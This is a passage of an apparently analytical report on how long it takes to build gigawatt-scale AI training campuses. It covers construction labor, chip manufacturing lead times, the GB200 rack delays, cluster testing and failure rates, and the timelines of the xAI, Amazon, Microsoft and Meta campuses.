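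Surveys show a widespread shortage of skilled labor. In Deloitte's 2025 survey, 63% of data center executives named this shortage as their main obstacle to finding staff. In a January 2026 survey by the Associated General Contractors, a trade group, 28% of construction firms expected hiring craft workers to get harder that year and another 26% expected it to stay difficult (EnergyNow, 2026). Based on job postings, the staffing company Randstad found that demand since late 2022 had grown by 67% for heating and cooling engineers, 30% for construction roles and 18% for electricians (Fortune, 2026).

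The workforce study that Chmura cites gives a peak of 0.7 to 2 workers per megawatt, or 700 to 2,000 for a gigawatt built all at once. The difficulty is finding that many people with the right skills in one place, often a small city where several projects are hiring. News stories often cite a trade group's estimate that US construction needed 349,000 additional workers in 2026. The group, Associated Builders and Contractors, expects the need to rise to 456,000 in 2027 (Ma 2026). Both figures cover every kind of construction, including houses and roads.

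Electricians in Abilene were leaving for sites that paid at least three times as much, according to CNBC reporting cited in Voltgrid News' *Data Center Labor Shortage* (2026). A local home builder told Construction Owners that houses were taking two months longer to build than before the data centers came. *Data center build-out creates new stress test for Georgia construction firms* (Hansen, 2026) describes a Georgia survey that found competition for skilled workers was affecting other developments.

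Developers of frontier campuses can afford to outbid other employers for workers. The consultancy STL Partners estimates that a month's delay at a 60 MW data center costs $14.2 million, according to the vendor blog Classet. At two workers per megawatt, that is about $118,000 per worker, more than most electricians earn in a year. Even if the estimate is several times too high, tripling wages to save a month could pay off.

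However, companies can't quickly get more experienced crews by spending more, and a contractor may have none free. In July 2026, contractors working on data centers had 11.4 months of work already signed, compared with 7.5 months for others, according to figures from Associated Builders and Contractors that Classet also quotes. The shortage probably adds more to the cost of a leading company's campus than to its schedule, while smaller developers and home builders face more of the delays. SynMax's finding that builds got faster in 2025 supports this, but nobody has published how many days projects lost for lack of workers.

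### Ways to build faster

Factory-built modules ease the labor shortage by leaving electricians fewer connections to make on site. Factory workers assemble and test blocks of power or cooling equipment while site crews pour foundations. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that hyperscalers paying high wages and housing workers in Abilene are turning to such modules for their next sites. But one late module can hold up a whole section of the building, and prefabrication didn't protect DataOne from late suppliers at Vineland.

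Repeating a design saves engineering work and lets a company buy the same parts for every site. SynMax cites this as one reason location now makes little difference to construction speed. However, any mistake in the design also appears at every site, and a new generation of chips can force changes at all of them.

Some companies avoid building a conventional shell. Meta has put chips in large fabric tents. One of these projects, the fastest build in SynMax's data, had its first structures up eight weeks after land clearing began. SynMax considers the tents riskier to operate and leaves them out of its median. Tents also save time only on the shell, so the power and cooling equipment has to be ready just as early. The same is true of reusing an existing building, as xAI did for its first cluster, and the old floor, ceiling height and power supply may need expensive changes.

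Ordering equipment early probably helps most, as it does with the grid connection. Large companies now reserve transformers and switchgear during planning, before they have all their permits. Suppliers want money in return, and Knuhtsen and colleagues have heard of advance payments of 10% to 15% for on-site power systems. At $2,500 per kilowatt, that would be $250 million to $375 million for a gigawatt, which a small developer may not have. A buyer whose permits fall through could lose the deposit.

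Companies can also buy from Chinese manufacturers. Knuhtsen and colleagues say these manufacturers have quietly eased some shortages, and think xAI probably uses transformers or breakers from one of them, Sieyuan. Such purchases could face tariffs or import restrictions.

Starting construction before the permits arrive is riskier than ordering equipment early. At Vineland, the city issued two stop-work orders, alleging that work on a liquefied gas tank and fuel cells had begun without its approval, according to WHYY's *City of Vineland, N.J. issues stop-work order to parts of data center*. WHYY's *Vineland planning board approves 2nd phase of 300-megawatt data center plan* reports that the city also approved a site plan for that equipment. The site gets temporary power from 62 gas generators. In August 2026, a drone's thermal camera showed at least 45 of them running without permits, according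 to Simon (2026), in *One of East Coast's largest data centers accused of 'violating federal law'*. If regulators ordered the generators off before the fuel cells were ready, the finished halls could lose much of their power.

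## Ordering and receiving the chips

Making a rack of AI chips takes most of a year, but a company can order it while contractors are still building the hall. TSMC, a Taiwanese manufacturer, makes most of the leading AI chips, including those that Nvidia, Google and Amazon design. A cluster's owner usually buys finished racks and doesn't deal with TSMC directly.

### From silicon wafer to finished rack

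| Stage | What happens | Approximate time |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | Chip designers and TSMC agree on future products and capacity | At least 2 to 3 years ahead |
| Fabrication | TSMC builds the circuits on wafers, thin discs of silicon that each hold dozens of large chips | 3 to 5 months |
| High-bandwidth memory | Memory makers stack thin memory chips and connect them vertically | About 6 months, in parallel with fabrication |
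| Advanced packaging | TSMC mounts the processors and memory side by side on a base with very fine wiring | 1 to 2 months |
| Assembly and testing | Server makers build the boards, servers and racks, and run them before shipping | 1 to 2 months |
| Shipment | Racks travel to the site by air, sea or truck | Days to weeks |

The planning figure comes from TSMC's *Q4 2025 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026). The figures for the other stages are rough because manufacturers rarely publish them, and the times vary with the chip and with how busy the factories are.

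Packaging can't begin until both the processors and the memory are ready. The whole process, starting from blank wafers, takes about 8 to 10 months, plus shipping. Epoch AI estimates that buyers wait very roughly half a year for tens of thousands of chips. The wait can be shorter than the full manufacturing time because Nvidia commits to memory and other supplies well in advance.

In January 2026, Nvidia announced that its newest generation, Vera Rubin, was in production, and it repeated the announcement in March and June (GamesBeat, *Nvidia Vera Rubin ramps into full production for fall launch*). The first $20 billion of Vera Rubin revenue came more than half a year after the January announcement, in the quarter that ended on October 25 (Shilov, 2026, *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion*). A production announcement is therefore a poor guide to when racks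 will be delivered.

### Wafers, packaging and memory

Several stages were short of capacity at once in 2025. In October TSMC told investors that capacity for both AI wafers and packaging was very tight, according to VectorShift's summary of the call. A month later an analyst asked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, whether power, financing, memory or chip manufacturing was the biggest limit on growth. Huang said all of them were constraints but planning could solve them, according to VectorShift.

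In January 2026, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, said wafers were the bottleneck. A large cloud company had told him that it started arranging its power supply five or six years earlier, and that he should concentrate on making more chips.

By July, Wei was pointing to packaging, saying in TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) that capacity was so tight that "it limits my customers' growth". He was answering a question about a competing packaging technology, which he welcomed because it would relieve some of the demand on TSMC. Companies rarely want to lose business to a competitor, so this is good evidence that TSMC couldn't keep up.

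Memory may have been just as scarce. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, Nvidia had to commit to buying up to $160 billion of it, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia revenue tops $96 billion as memory commitments soar to $160 billion*. Those commitments included a supply agreement with the Korean manufacturer SK hynix. Wei joked that he envied a memory company's 86% gross margin, when TSMC's was about 68%. Margins that high usually mean buyers are competing for a limited supply. Shilov reports that Nvidia's total commitments to suppliers and customers had reached $540 billion by November.

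### Why chip factories can't catch up quickly

A major upgrade of an existing chip factory takes about two years, according to Epoch AI. Delivery of the machines, mostly from the Dutch company ASML, takes 12 to 18 months of that. A new factory takes four to five years, including permits and other preparation. Wei's figure for a new factory is two to three years, which presumably excludes much of the preparation.

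Construction of TSMC's second factory in Arizona was complete by January 2026, but the company doesn't expect volume production there until the second half of 2027, at least 18 months later. Equipping the building takes a large part of the schedule, as it does for a data center.

The Arizona factory is one of three that will add capacity for 3-nanometer chips, a generation that TSMC uses for AI processors and for the bottom layer of some memory stacks. TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026) gives these dates for volume production:

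- Tainan, Taiwan: first half of 2027
- Arizona: second half of 2027
- Japan: 2028

TSMC doesn't normally add capacity for a generation of chips after reaching the planned amount, but it made an exception because of AI demand. Until the new factories open, it is converting machines from the older 5-nanometer generation and trying to produce more wafers at its existing factories.

Packaging plants also take time to build. In January 2026 TSMC was still applying for permits for its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona, so many of the wafers it makes there presumably have to go abroad for packaging.

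In January TSMC planned to invest $52 billion to $56 billion in 2026, and in July it raised this to between $60 billion and $64 billion. C.C. Wei, its chief executive, said that the original amount would add almost no supply in 2026 and only a little in 2027, with the large increase coming in 2028 and 2029. A campus that opens in 2028 may therefore get chips more easily than one that opens in 2027. That depends on demand, which Wei expects to stay very strong until 2029 or 2030.

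### How long buyers have waited

In 2023 buyers waited tens of weeks for Nvidia's Hopper-generation H100 chip. The next generation, Blackwell, was also scarce from the start. CRN's *Nvidia*, an article about the company's November 2024 earnings call, quotes chief financial officer Colette Kress as expecting demand to exceed supply for several quarters of the fiscal year that began in January 2025.

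The shortage lasted at least that long. In 2025 a JPMorgan analyst put the wait for an improved version, Blackwell Ultra, at "quarters, not months", according to the hardware news site Wccftech. Huang said in an NVIDIA statement in November 2025 that "cloud GPUs are sold out".

Vera Rubin racks were shipping in volume by autumn 2026, but Nvidia hasn't published a waiting time for new orders. Kress, now also interim chief executive, said in November that Nvidia's supply agreements run through the end of the decade (Kerravala, 2026, *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang*). Those agreements should help Nvidia get parts, but they don't guarantee any customer an early delivery.

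Google and Amazon don't publish waiting times for their own chips. By using Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, the two companies can avoid waiting for Nvidia's racks, but they still face shortages of the wafers, memory and packaging that these chips and Nvidia's both need. TSMC said in April that it doesn't "play favorites" among its customers.

The payment schedule for the staged loans for Anthropic's TPUs suggests that such chips can arrive at a rate of at least 60 MW every three or four weeks. This doesn't include the time between the order and the first delivery.

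### Why early buyers seldom wait for chips

One campus needs only a small part of Nvidia's output. Nvidia reported data center revenue of $107.6 billion for the quarter that ended in October 2026. Epoch AI estimates that servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt, so that much spending would equip about 4 GW, and an order for 1 GW would equal roughly three weeks of sales. The comparison is crude because newer racks may cost more per gigawatt and other companies supply some of the parts. Even so, it suggests that a large buyer spends most of its wait while Nvidia fills other customers' orders.

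Ordering the chips early keeps them from delaying the project. Suppose the building takes 20 months and the chips take 10. If the company orders the chips when construction starts, they can arrive up to 10 months late without causing a delay. If it waits until the building is ready, the hall will stand empty for 10 months, or longer if other companies have already reserved the next year's production. The company may also have to settle for older chips.

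A buyer also needs money to hold its place in the queue for chips. Nscale, for example, still has to finance its Anthropic project in West Virginia. A delay in financing could delay the chips, even if the building stays on schedule.

Reserving early doesn't help if the hardware itself is late, as Nvidia's customers found out with the first Blackwell racks.

### The GB200 delays

The liquid-cooled GB200 NVL72 was Nvidia's first rack to link 72 GPUs so closely that they could work almost like a single large chip. Problems with the chip came first, followed by problems with the rack:

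| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| March 2024 | Nvidia announced the GB200 rack |
| August 2024 | Nvidia told investors that it had changed the Blackwell chip's mask, the stencil for printing its circuits, so that more of the chips would work |
| November 2024 | Press reports described overheating in the racks |
| January 2025 | The Information reported overheating and faulty connections between chips, and said that Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had cut some of their orders |
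| May 2025 | The Financial Times reported that suppliers had fixed the main faults, including leaks, and were increasing shipments |
| June 2025 | The first GB200 racks reached Abilene |

A new mask adds months because new wafers have to go through fabrication and packaging again. Faults in the rack are harder for a data center to handle, since they can appear after the building has been designed around that rack.

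Microsoft had planned to put at least 50,000 Blackwell chips in one of its data centers in Phoenix, according to the January report by The Information. As the delays grew, OpenAI asked for older Hopper chips instead. These would have kept the site from sitting idle but provided less computing capacity with the same building and power supply.

The effect on other sites is harder to measure. At Denton, the redesign for the GB200 was one of several causes of delay. Abilene's first shell was complete six months before the racks arrived, but contractors needed much of that time to install power and cooling, so the late racks may have delayed the project little or not at all.

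Hyperscalers brought Vera Rubin racks into production in about a month, half the time the first Blackwell racks took, according to Kerravala. One likely reason is that Nvidia kept 72 GPUs in each rack. Wccftech suggests that Nvidia had also learned from the earlier switch to Blackwell Ultra, when a new board design caused "significant complications".

The next major redesign is Nvidia's Kyber rack, which will hold 144 of the larger Rubin Ultra chips and replace the cables inside the rack with a rigid circuit board. In July 2026 Tom's Hardware reported that Kyber had been delayed by more than a year, to 2028. Signals weaken as they travel through a board with so many layers, and the rack is also hard to power and cool. Nvidia still plans to release Rubin Ultra in 2027, so the first of these chips will presumably go into a different rack. A developer that designed its halls around Kyber may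 have to revise those designs.

### Matching deliveries to finished halls

Ordering chips too early is expensive because they lose value in storage. If a company writes off $26 billion of servers and networking per gigawatt evenly over five years, it loses about $430 million per gigawatt for each month the equipment is stored, plus the rent the chips could have earned.

Newer chips also make better use of scarce electricity. NVIDIA advertises up to ten times as many tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process) per megawatt for Vera Rubin as for the GB200. That is the seller's best case and applies to running models, so the gain in training may be much smaller. Still, a company that stores GB200 racks for a year would fill a new hall with chips a generation old.

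In an interview released around the start of November 2025, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, said that the company was short of powered buildings rather than chips, and that it could end up with chips in inventory that it couldn't plug in. He didn't say how many. Wei's unnamed cloud customer said the opposite two months later. Both may well have been right about their own companies, since a company that had secured its power years earlier would run out of chips first.

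TSMC has its own reasons to worry about unused chips, since customers with full warehouses would eventually order less. Wei said in July that he believed each customer's forecast of its needs, but that the forecasts couldn't all be true. TSMC therefore checks the progress of the data centers, including their buildings, locations and racks, before adding capacity.

Buyers can reduce the risk by spreading deliveries over many months, so that each batch arrives as another hall becomes ready. Staged loans like Anthropic's suit this approach, because a company that borrowed for the whole order at once would pay interest on racks it could not yet install.

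Hyperscalers can also reserve chips before deciding exactly where to install them, and send a batch to another campus if one hall is late. This works best if the halls share a rack design, with the same power and cooling connections. A small cloud company with one large site has nowhere else to install the chips, so it needs either a very reliable construction schedule or a supplier that will let it postpone delivery.

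## Networking, testing and starting the first training run

The first training job on a new cluster can start within weeks of the first racks' arrival. Getting a whole building to run one large job reliably usually takes a few months, or longer if the racks are a new design. During that time technicians connect the racks to power, coolant and the network, and engineers test the hardware in larger and larger groups.

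### Connecting the racks

Technicians roll each rack into place, connect it to the building's power supply and coolant pipes, and check for leaks before switching it on. A leak can affect other racks on the same cooling loop. CoreWeave (2026) has developed a valve for its newest Nvidia racks that monitors flow, pressure and leaks, and can shut off one rack without disrupting nearby racks.

The network takes more work, because technicians have to link the racks, mostly with optical fiber. In a network with three layers of switches, each GPU can need about one cable per layer, so a building with 50,000 GPUs could need up to 150,000 cables. If 1% of those were faulty or in the wrong port, technicians would have 1,500 to find and fix. HotHardware's *Configuring 100K NVIDIA H200 GPUs Usually Takes Years But Musk Did It* quotes Nvidia's Jensen Huang as saying that these clusters need far more connections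 between servers than an ordinary data center.

Crews can lay much of the fiber before the racks arrive, which takes that work off the critical path. NVIDIA has also shortened assembly of the server trays in its Vera Rubin racks by removing their internal cables and hoses, though the racks still need external cables.

### From one server to a trial job

Engineers test single servers first because a fault is much easier to find in one server than in a cluster of thousands. The table combines the procedure in CoreWeave's *Day 1* with the tests that *Healthy by design* (Akesson and Volta, 2026) describes for the cloud service of Crusoe, the developer of the Abilene campus.

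| Step | What it can find | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection | Missing or wrong parts, bad power and network connections | Depends on the size of the crew |
| Firmware upgrades (the software built into each part) | Parts that fail to update | 1 to 2 hours per server |
| Observation with the server switched on | Hardware that fails early, network connections that drop | No published length |
| Burn-in | Faults in chips, memory and storage that appear only under heavy load | 24 hours per server at CoreWeave |
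| Communication tests within and between servers | Slow links, bad cables, misconfigured ports | Repeated as more racks join |
| Trial training job | Software faults, and problems that appear only when everything runs together | No standard length |

Other operators test for less time. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes an acceptance test of 2 to 2.5 hours for each server, plus tests of whole racks for clusters of Nvidia's GB300. Thousands of servers can run these tests at once, so a larger cluster doesn't need much more testing time, though it does need more repairs.

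Burn-in is necessary because a defective GPU can start normally and pass a light test. Crusoe raises and lowers each GPU's load 20 times, since some power faults appear only when the load changes. It also checks each GPU's connection to the rest of the server, which can lose 75% of its bandwidth without causing an error.

The communication tests help locate faults as well as detect them. If GPUs exchange data at full speed within each server but not between two servers, the problem is probably in the network. On clusters with AMD chips, if the link between servers A and B fails, Crusoe tests A with a third server to see whether A or B is at fault.

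Simple mistakes are common in new clusters. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), a report on an open language model, describes two clusters where burn-in revealed that cables were loose and the communication software listed servers in the wrong order. Engineers needed the hardware vendors' help to fix the problems. Some machines keep failing after repair, and *BlueLM-2.5-3B Technical Report* (2025) describes excluding them before large training runs.

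According to *Guard* (2026), servers can pass the usual burn-in tests and still slow down during sustained training, because the tests are short and use artificial calculations. Engineers therefore have to keep looking for bad servers after training begins.

### Why training needs more testing than serving users

When a cluster answers users' requests, each request goes to a small group of chips. If that group fails, software can send its requests to groups that still work, so a cluster with 1% of its servers broken loses roughly 1% of its capacity.

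The chips in a training job normally work in step, so one failed chip can force the whole job to restart, and a slow chip makes all the others wait. While training Llama 3, Meta found that one slow GPU could hold back thousands of others.

*Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* (2025) points out that when many GPUs work as one tightly linked group, losing one can put the whole group out of use. A single fault in an eight-GPU server affects at most eight GPUs, but in a newer rack of 72 it can affect many more.

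### How often a large cluster fails

Meta published unusually detailed figures in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024). Over 54 days, a training job on 16,384 H100 GPUs stopped 466 times. Operators had planned 47 of those interruptions, for upgrades and changes to the settings, and the other 419 were unexpected:

54 × 24 hours ÷ 419 = 3.1 hours between unexpected interruptions

If each GPU in a cluster of 100,000 failed at the same rate:

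3.1 hours × 16,384 ÷ 100,000 = 0.51 hours, or about 30 minutes

*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives 2.78 hours as the average time between hardware failures for the same job. That figure matches the average for all 466 interruptions, including planned ones. Meta attributed about 78% of the unexpected interruptions to confirmed or suspected hardware problems, which would put those about four hours apart on average.

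Faults in the GPUs and their memory caused 268 of the 419 unexpected interruptions, or 64%. (Meta's figure of 58.7% is too low because Meta listed the 148 interruptions from faulty GPUs as 30.1% of the total instead of 35.3%.) The job still spent over 90% of its time on useful training. Engineers had to intervene significantly only three times, and software handled the other interruptions.

#### Results from larger clusters

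Meta has since reported on jobs with about 32,000 and 100,000 GPUs. In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026), Salpekar, Varma and colleagues found 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers in the smaller job. The Llama 3 job had about 3.8, with eight GPUs per server, so reliability had improved. At the lower rate, a job on 100,000 GPUs would be interrupted every 50 minutes.

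Salpekar and colleagues put the time between failures at 18 minutes for 100,000 GPUs. They call the figure an estimate in one place and production data in another, so it is best treated as approximate. The extra network equipment between buildings and the age of the hardware could both affect the failure rate. *Nonuniform-Tensor-Parallelism* cites an earlier cluster of about 16,000 GPUs whose failure rate varied sevenfold over time.

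Network links alone could cause frequent failures. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that assumes each GPU's link to its switch lasts five years on average. With 100,000 links, one would fail about every 26 minutes.

| Basis of the estimate | Time between failures at 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job, scaled up | 50 minutes |
| Llama 3 job, scaled up | 30 minutes |
| Network links that last five years | 26 minutes |
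| Figure from Salpekar and colleagues | 18 minutes |

These estimates agree well enough for planning. A cluster this large has to recover from failures automatically, because testing beforehand will not prevent them. It also needs spare servers. If a failure occurs every half hour, 78% of failures are in the hardware, and each repair takes four days, about 150 servers, or 1.2% of the cluster, would be out of use at any time.

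#### Why recovery time matters

Restarting a job also takes longer as the cluster grows. Salpekar and colleagues found that setting up the connections between GPUs took 17 seconds for 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds for 98,000, using Meta's own software. *Collective Communication for 100k+ GPUs* (Si, Balaji and colleagues, 2025) reports that this software starts jobs up to 11 times faster at 96,000 GPUs.

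The full restart at 100,000 GPUs took up to 10 minutes. With a failure every 18 minutes, a 10-minute restart would leave only 8 minutes for training, or 44% of the time. The 32,000-GPU job was training 95% to 97% of the time. At those rates, the larger cluster would do only about 1.4 times as much useful training with three times as many GPUs.

Meta reduced the time lost to server failures with software that divides the cluster into groups of thousands of GPUs, each training its own copy of the model on different data. After every step, the groups combine their updates to the model. If a server fails, only its group restarts while the others continue training. This cut the interruption from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of time spent on useful training to 80%.

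A developer that waits for the full cluster before testing its recovery software could spend more time on restarts than on installing the racks. Testing on a smaller cluster first helps, but some problems appear only at full size.

### New hardware and silent errors

New hardware tends to fail more often at first. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) describes training language models on a cluster that had never been in production, which made faulty GPUs more likely and required extra maintenance and performance tests.

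Microsoft Research's *SIGMA* (2025) describes a cluster of more than 1,600 AI chips of a new type that had 5.52 disruptions a day, roughly seven times as many per chip as in the Llama 3 job. Many training jobs failed within 5 to 20 minutes, often before any calculations began, which suggested that some servers were already faulty. Removing a faulty server, repairing it and returning it to use took almost five days on average.

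Microsoft then began testing every server before assigning it a job, and automated most of the repair process. It deployed the new system on 2,144 chips in April 2025. By July, jobs on 2,048 chips were running for more than 79 hours without interruption, and the average time to recover a failed job had fallen from 2.5 hours to under 10 minutes. Microsoft says effective use of the cluster reached 94%, almost eight times the original level, which implies it started at about 12%.

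Some of Microsoft's problems came from software written for the new chips and from the model's design. One numerical bug took four days to diagnose. A poor choice of starting values took two weeks to diagnose and wasted 15 days of training. With an unfamiliar chip, engineers can't easily tell whether the hardware, the software or the model is at fault.

#### Wrong answers without an error message

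A defective chip can produce wrong results without reporting an error, which engineers call silent data corruption. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) explains that the defect may appear only under certain conditions or after enough stress. Because the chips combine their results, one bad server can corrupt the whole model.

These errors are rare but slow to trace. In Meta's 32,000-GPU job, silent and other numerical errors caused 37 of 678 interruptions. Salpekar and colleagues traced all 37 to seven servers, and each investigation took from several hours to several days. In one case, 32 of a model's two trillion values had suddenly become enormous. At ByteDance, Wan and colleagues needed more than eight hours of stress testing to identify the GPUs behind one silent error.

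Meta now looks for such servers by running the same short training job several times on one machine. Any difference between the results points to a fault. Adding this test to burn-in could help, though it would still miss defects that appear only after months of use.

A good operator can keep a large job running despite this. ByteDance achieved 97% useful training time over three months on 9,600 GPUs. Across all its training jobs in a three-month period, its system identified 38,236 failures with clear symptoms and 5,948 without. Many of the failures were software errors, so these numbers don't measure hardware reliability.

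### How long bring-up takes

| Cluster | Start | End | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI's Colossus, 2024 | First rack on the floor | Training began | 19 days |
| Abilene, 2025 | First racks, in June | Early training, by July 22 | 3 to 7 weeks |
| Abilene's first building, 2025 | First racks, in June | Fully operational, by estimate | 3 to 4 months |
| Microsoft's new chips, 2025 | New testing system, in April | Runs of more than 79 hours, by July | About 3 months |

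According to TechPowerUp, the 19-day record at Colossus was the time from the first rack's arrival until training began, within a 122-day construction project. HotHardware's headline described this as setting up 100,000 GPUs in 19 days, but the claim doesn't specify how many GPUs the first job used. Installing all 100,000 in that time would have meant more than 5,000 a day, with almost no time left to test the last ones.

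The 19-day figure also excludes the work that made the quick start possible, such as preparing the hall, laying cables and ordering the servers. It doesn't show how soon the whole cluster could run a single job, or how often that job failed. A well-prepared team could plausibly start a first job within 19 days, but that is much too short an estimate for bringing up a complete frontier cluster.

Abilene is a better guide because its racks were a new design. At the end of June 2025, Epoch AI described the first building as not quite finished, although racks were already arriving. Some of the 3 to 4 months may therefore have been spent on construction. But a building with 50,000 GPUs contains almost 700 NVL72 racks, so even at ten racks a day, installation alone would take ten weeks. Testing each server takes a day or two, which adds little to that.

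A building full of working racks may still not be ready for the largest training runs. Patel and Nishball (August 2025) wrote in *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* that nobody, including the most advanced AI developers, had completed a large training run on GB200 racks. The copper connections between the 72 GPUs in each rack remained unreliable even after extensive burn-in, and the tools for finding faults were poor. This is consistent with the "early training" at Abilene, which may have used only a small part of the site.

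Experience has since made bring-up faster. CoreWeave claims in *Why AI Factories Need Proof Before Production* that it brought GB300 racks into service "in a matter of weeks", and hyperscalers were also quicker with Vera Rubin than with Blackwell. These times are for first use of a new product, and bringing up a full building takes longer. For example, CoreWeave's June 2026 announcement that it had validated Vera Rubin was about its first rack.

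A reasonable schedule for a familiar design allows two to six weeks from the first racks to the first useful job, and two to four months for a large building. A new design could need a few more months before it can run the largest jobs reliably. Most of the work can proceed hall by hall, so bring-up in the early halls doesn't delay the campus while later halls are still under construction.

The last hall has no such float, so every day spent on its bring-up delays the complete cluster, even if power, construction and chips were the main causes of the earlier wait. Bring-up becomes the largest remaining delay when a powered hall and its racks are ready on time but the rack design is new, or when the developer needs every building for one job.

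### Starting before the campus is complete

A developer can start training before the last building is finished if it can add chips during the run. Epoch AI considers this possible with enough engineering work. It also estimates that runs longer than about nine months aren't worthwhile, because runs that start later would benefit from better chips and methods.

Suppose a campus has four equal buildings that open two months apart, starting in month 0, and a run needs as much computing as one building could do in 24 months. If the developer waits until all four are open in month 6, the run finishes in month 12. If it starts with the first building and adds the others as they open, half of the work is done by month 6, and the run finishes in month 9. The benefit is smaller if the early buildings would otherwise have trained another useful model.

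#### Between buildings on one campus

The buildings need a shared network. Si and colleagues describe one at Meta that can connect hundreds of thousands of GPUs in nearby buildings, with room to add more buildings. Compared with messages within a rack, messages take 7 times as long between racks in the same zone, 15 times as long between zones of one building, and 30 times as long between buildings. If all the GPUs send data to another building at once, each gets only about 36% of its full bandwidth.

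Meta keeps each copy of the model inside one building, so the most frequent messages stay there and only the combined results of each step have to travel between buildings. A new building can then add more copies to the run. Adding copies also increases the amount of data per step, but developers often do this anyway, and Meta quadrupled the amount during the Llama 3 run.

#### Between distant sites

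The same method can work over longer distances if the link is fast enough. Suppose two sites train a model with a trillion parameters (the numbers a model learns), and each site sends two bytes per parameter, or 16 terabits, after every step. Steps in Meta's largest tests took about 20 seconds, so a link would need to carry at least 800 gigabits per second to send the data within one step. A link of 100 gigabits per second would take 160 seconds, and the chips could spend most of their time waiting.

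Distance matters less than bandwidth here. A round trip between sites 1,500 km apart takes light about 15 milliseconds through fiber. That delay is too long for the constant exchanges within a copy of the model, but negligible for an exchange that happens once every 20 seconds.

*Distributed Training using an Intelligent Network* (2026) describes fully synchronizing distant sites over wide-area networks as infeasible, and proposes network equipment that sums the sites' results in transit to reduce traffic. *GeoPipe* (2025) says slow shared links can hold up the whole job, but describes dedicated high-speed networks as too expensive. That may be true for most users, but a company spending tens of billions of dollars on a campus could probably afford its own fiber, if it can get the route.

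Memory is another constraint. If every site needs a complete copy of the model, the site with the least memory limits the model's size. *FoMoE* (2026) proposes a method for models made of many specialized parts that doesn't require every site to hold every part.

Public tests of training over long distances have been small. GeoPipe used 64 chips at three data centers, and *Taming Latency and Bandwidth* (2025) cites a 10-billion-parameter model trained on up to 112 H100s in five countries. NVIDIA advertises 1.9 times the throughput between sites with its new network equipment, but a seller's claim is weak evidence for how a full frontier run would perform. Adding nearby buildings to a run is the safer way to start early, since Meta has already trained across several buildings with about 100,000 GPUs.

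## Timelines of the gigawatt campuses outside Stargate

The largest AI campuses outside the Stargate program belong to xAI (now part of SpaceX), Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. The fastest opened four months after construction began, and the slowest will take four years if its current schedule holds.

The table's milestones and its power figures for late November 2026 come from Epoch AI. The gigawatt column gives IT power multiplied by Epoch AI's default overhead factors, which are 1.4 for xAI and 1.2 for the three hyperscalers.

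| Campus | Construction start | First operational | Months between | 1 GW of facility power | IT power, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, Tennessee (xAI) | April 2024 | August 2024 | 4 | Too small | 340 MW |
| Colossus 2, Tennessee (xAI) | February 2025 | October 2025 | 8 | April to June 2026 | 1,246 MW |
| New Carlisle, Indiana (Amazon, for Anthropic) | February 2024 | June 2025 | 16 | March 2026 | 1,037 MW |
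| Fairwater Atlanta, Georgia (Microsoft) | April 2023 | October 2025 | 30 | Not reached | 636 MW |
| Fairwater Wisconsin (Microsoft) | July 2023 | April 2026 | 33 | May 2028, expected | 369 MW |
| Prometheus, Ohio (Meta) | April 2022 | September 2025 | 41 | July 2027, expected | 676 MW |
| Hyperion, Louisiana (Meta) | December 2024 | End of 2028, expected | 48 | End of 2028, expected | 0 MW |

The gigawatt dates are approximate. Epoch AI expects about 80% of the IT power estimates in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

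### How xAI finished Colossus 1 in 122 days

In 2024 xAI turned an empty factory in Memphis into a working cluster of 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips in 122 days. Elon Musk, who runs the company, had first heard that a new data center would take 18 to 24 months, according to the Wikipedia article *Colossus (supercomputer)*. The company instead chose a vacant Electrolux plant that had opened in 2012.

Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* gives a similar duration. Construction began on April 24, 2024, with a new road on the site. About 25,000 H100s were running by August 11 (day 109) and 100,000 by September 2 (day 131). The nine-day difference could easily come from counting from or to a different event.

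The old factory already had walls, a roof and a floor. At Abilene, contractors needed about six months just to get that far.

Some of the power came from rented mobile generators, which arrived in June 2024, about three months before the first cluster powered up, according to Cleanview. The 100,000 chips would have needed about 195 MW including cooling, based on Epoch AI's factor of 1.4. A second substation was almost connected in March 2025, and the cables of a third were in place by February 2026, so waiting for the full grid supply would have added well over a year.

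The chips were also available, because Nvidia was already making H100s in large numbers. A rack takes 8 to 10 months to make, so the factories must have started on many of these chips before xAI began work on the building.

The 122 days therefore leave out a good deal:

- Finding the site, raising the money and ordering the chips
- Most of the time needed to make the chips
- Building the factory in the first place
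- Completing the permanent power and cooling systems
- Expanding beyond the first 100,000 chips

Companies can announce computing capacity before it is running. xAI announced 200,000 GPUs three months after deploying the first 100,000, but according to Epoch AI, that many were not running until February 17, 2025, five and a half months after the first 100,000.

xAI also had to do some of the work twice. It started with air-cooled chillers and later replaced them with cooling towers. During the changeover in the autumn of 2025, Epoch AI estimates that usable IT power fell from 340 MW to 268 MW. About a fifth of the site was out of use for at least seven weeks.

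A rich company might match the 122 days if it already had an empty industrial building, rented generators and chips on the way, but it could not if it started with bare land.

### Colossus 2 and the 12-month gigawatt

For its next campus, xAI again started with an existing building, a warehouse of about a million square feet according to SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* dates the first land clearing beside the warehouse to February 28, 2025. xAI put the gas turbines nearby in Southaven, Mississippi, possibly because it expected faster approval there than in Tennessee.

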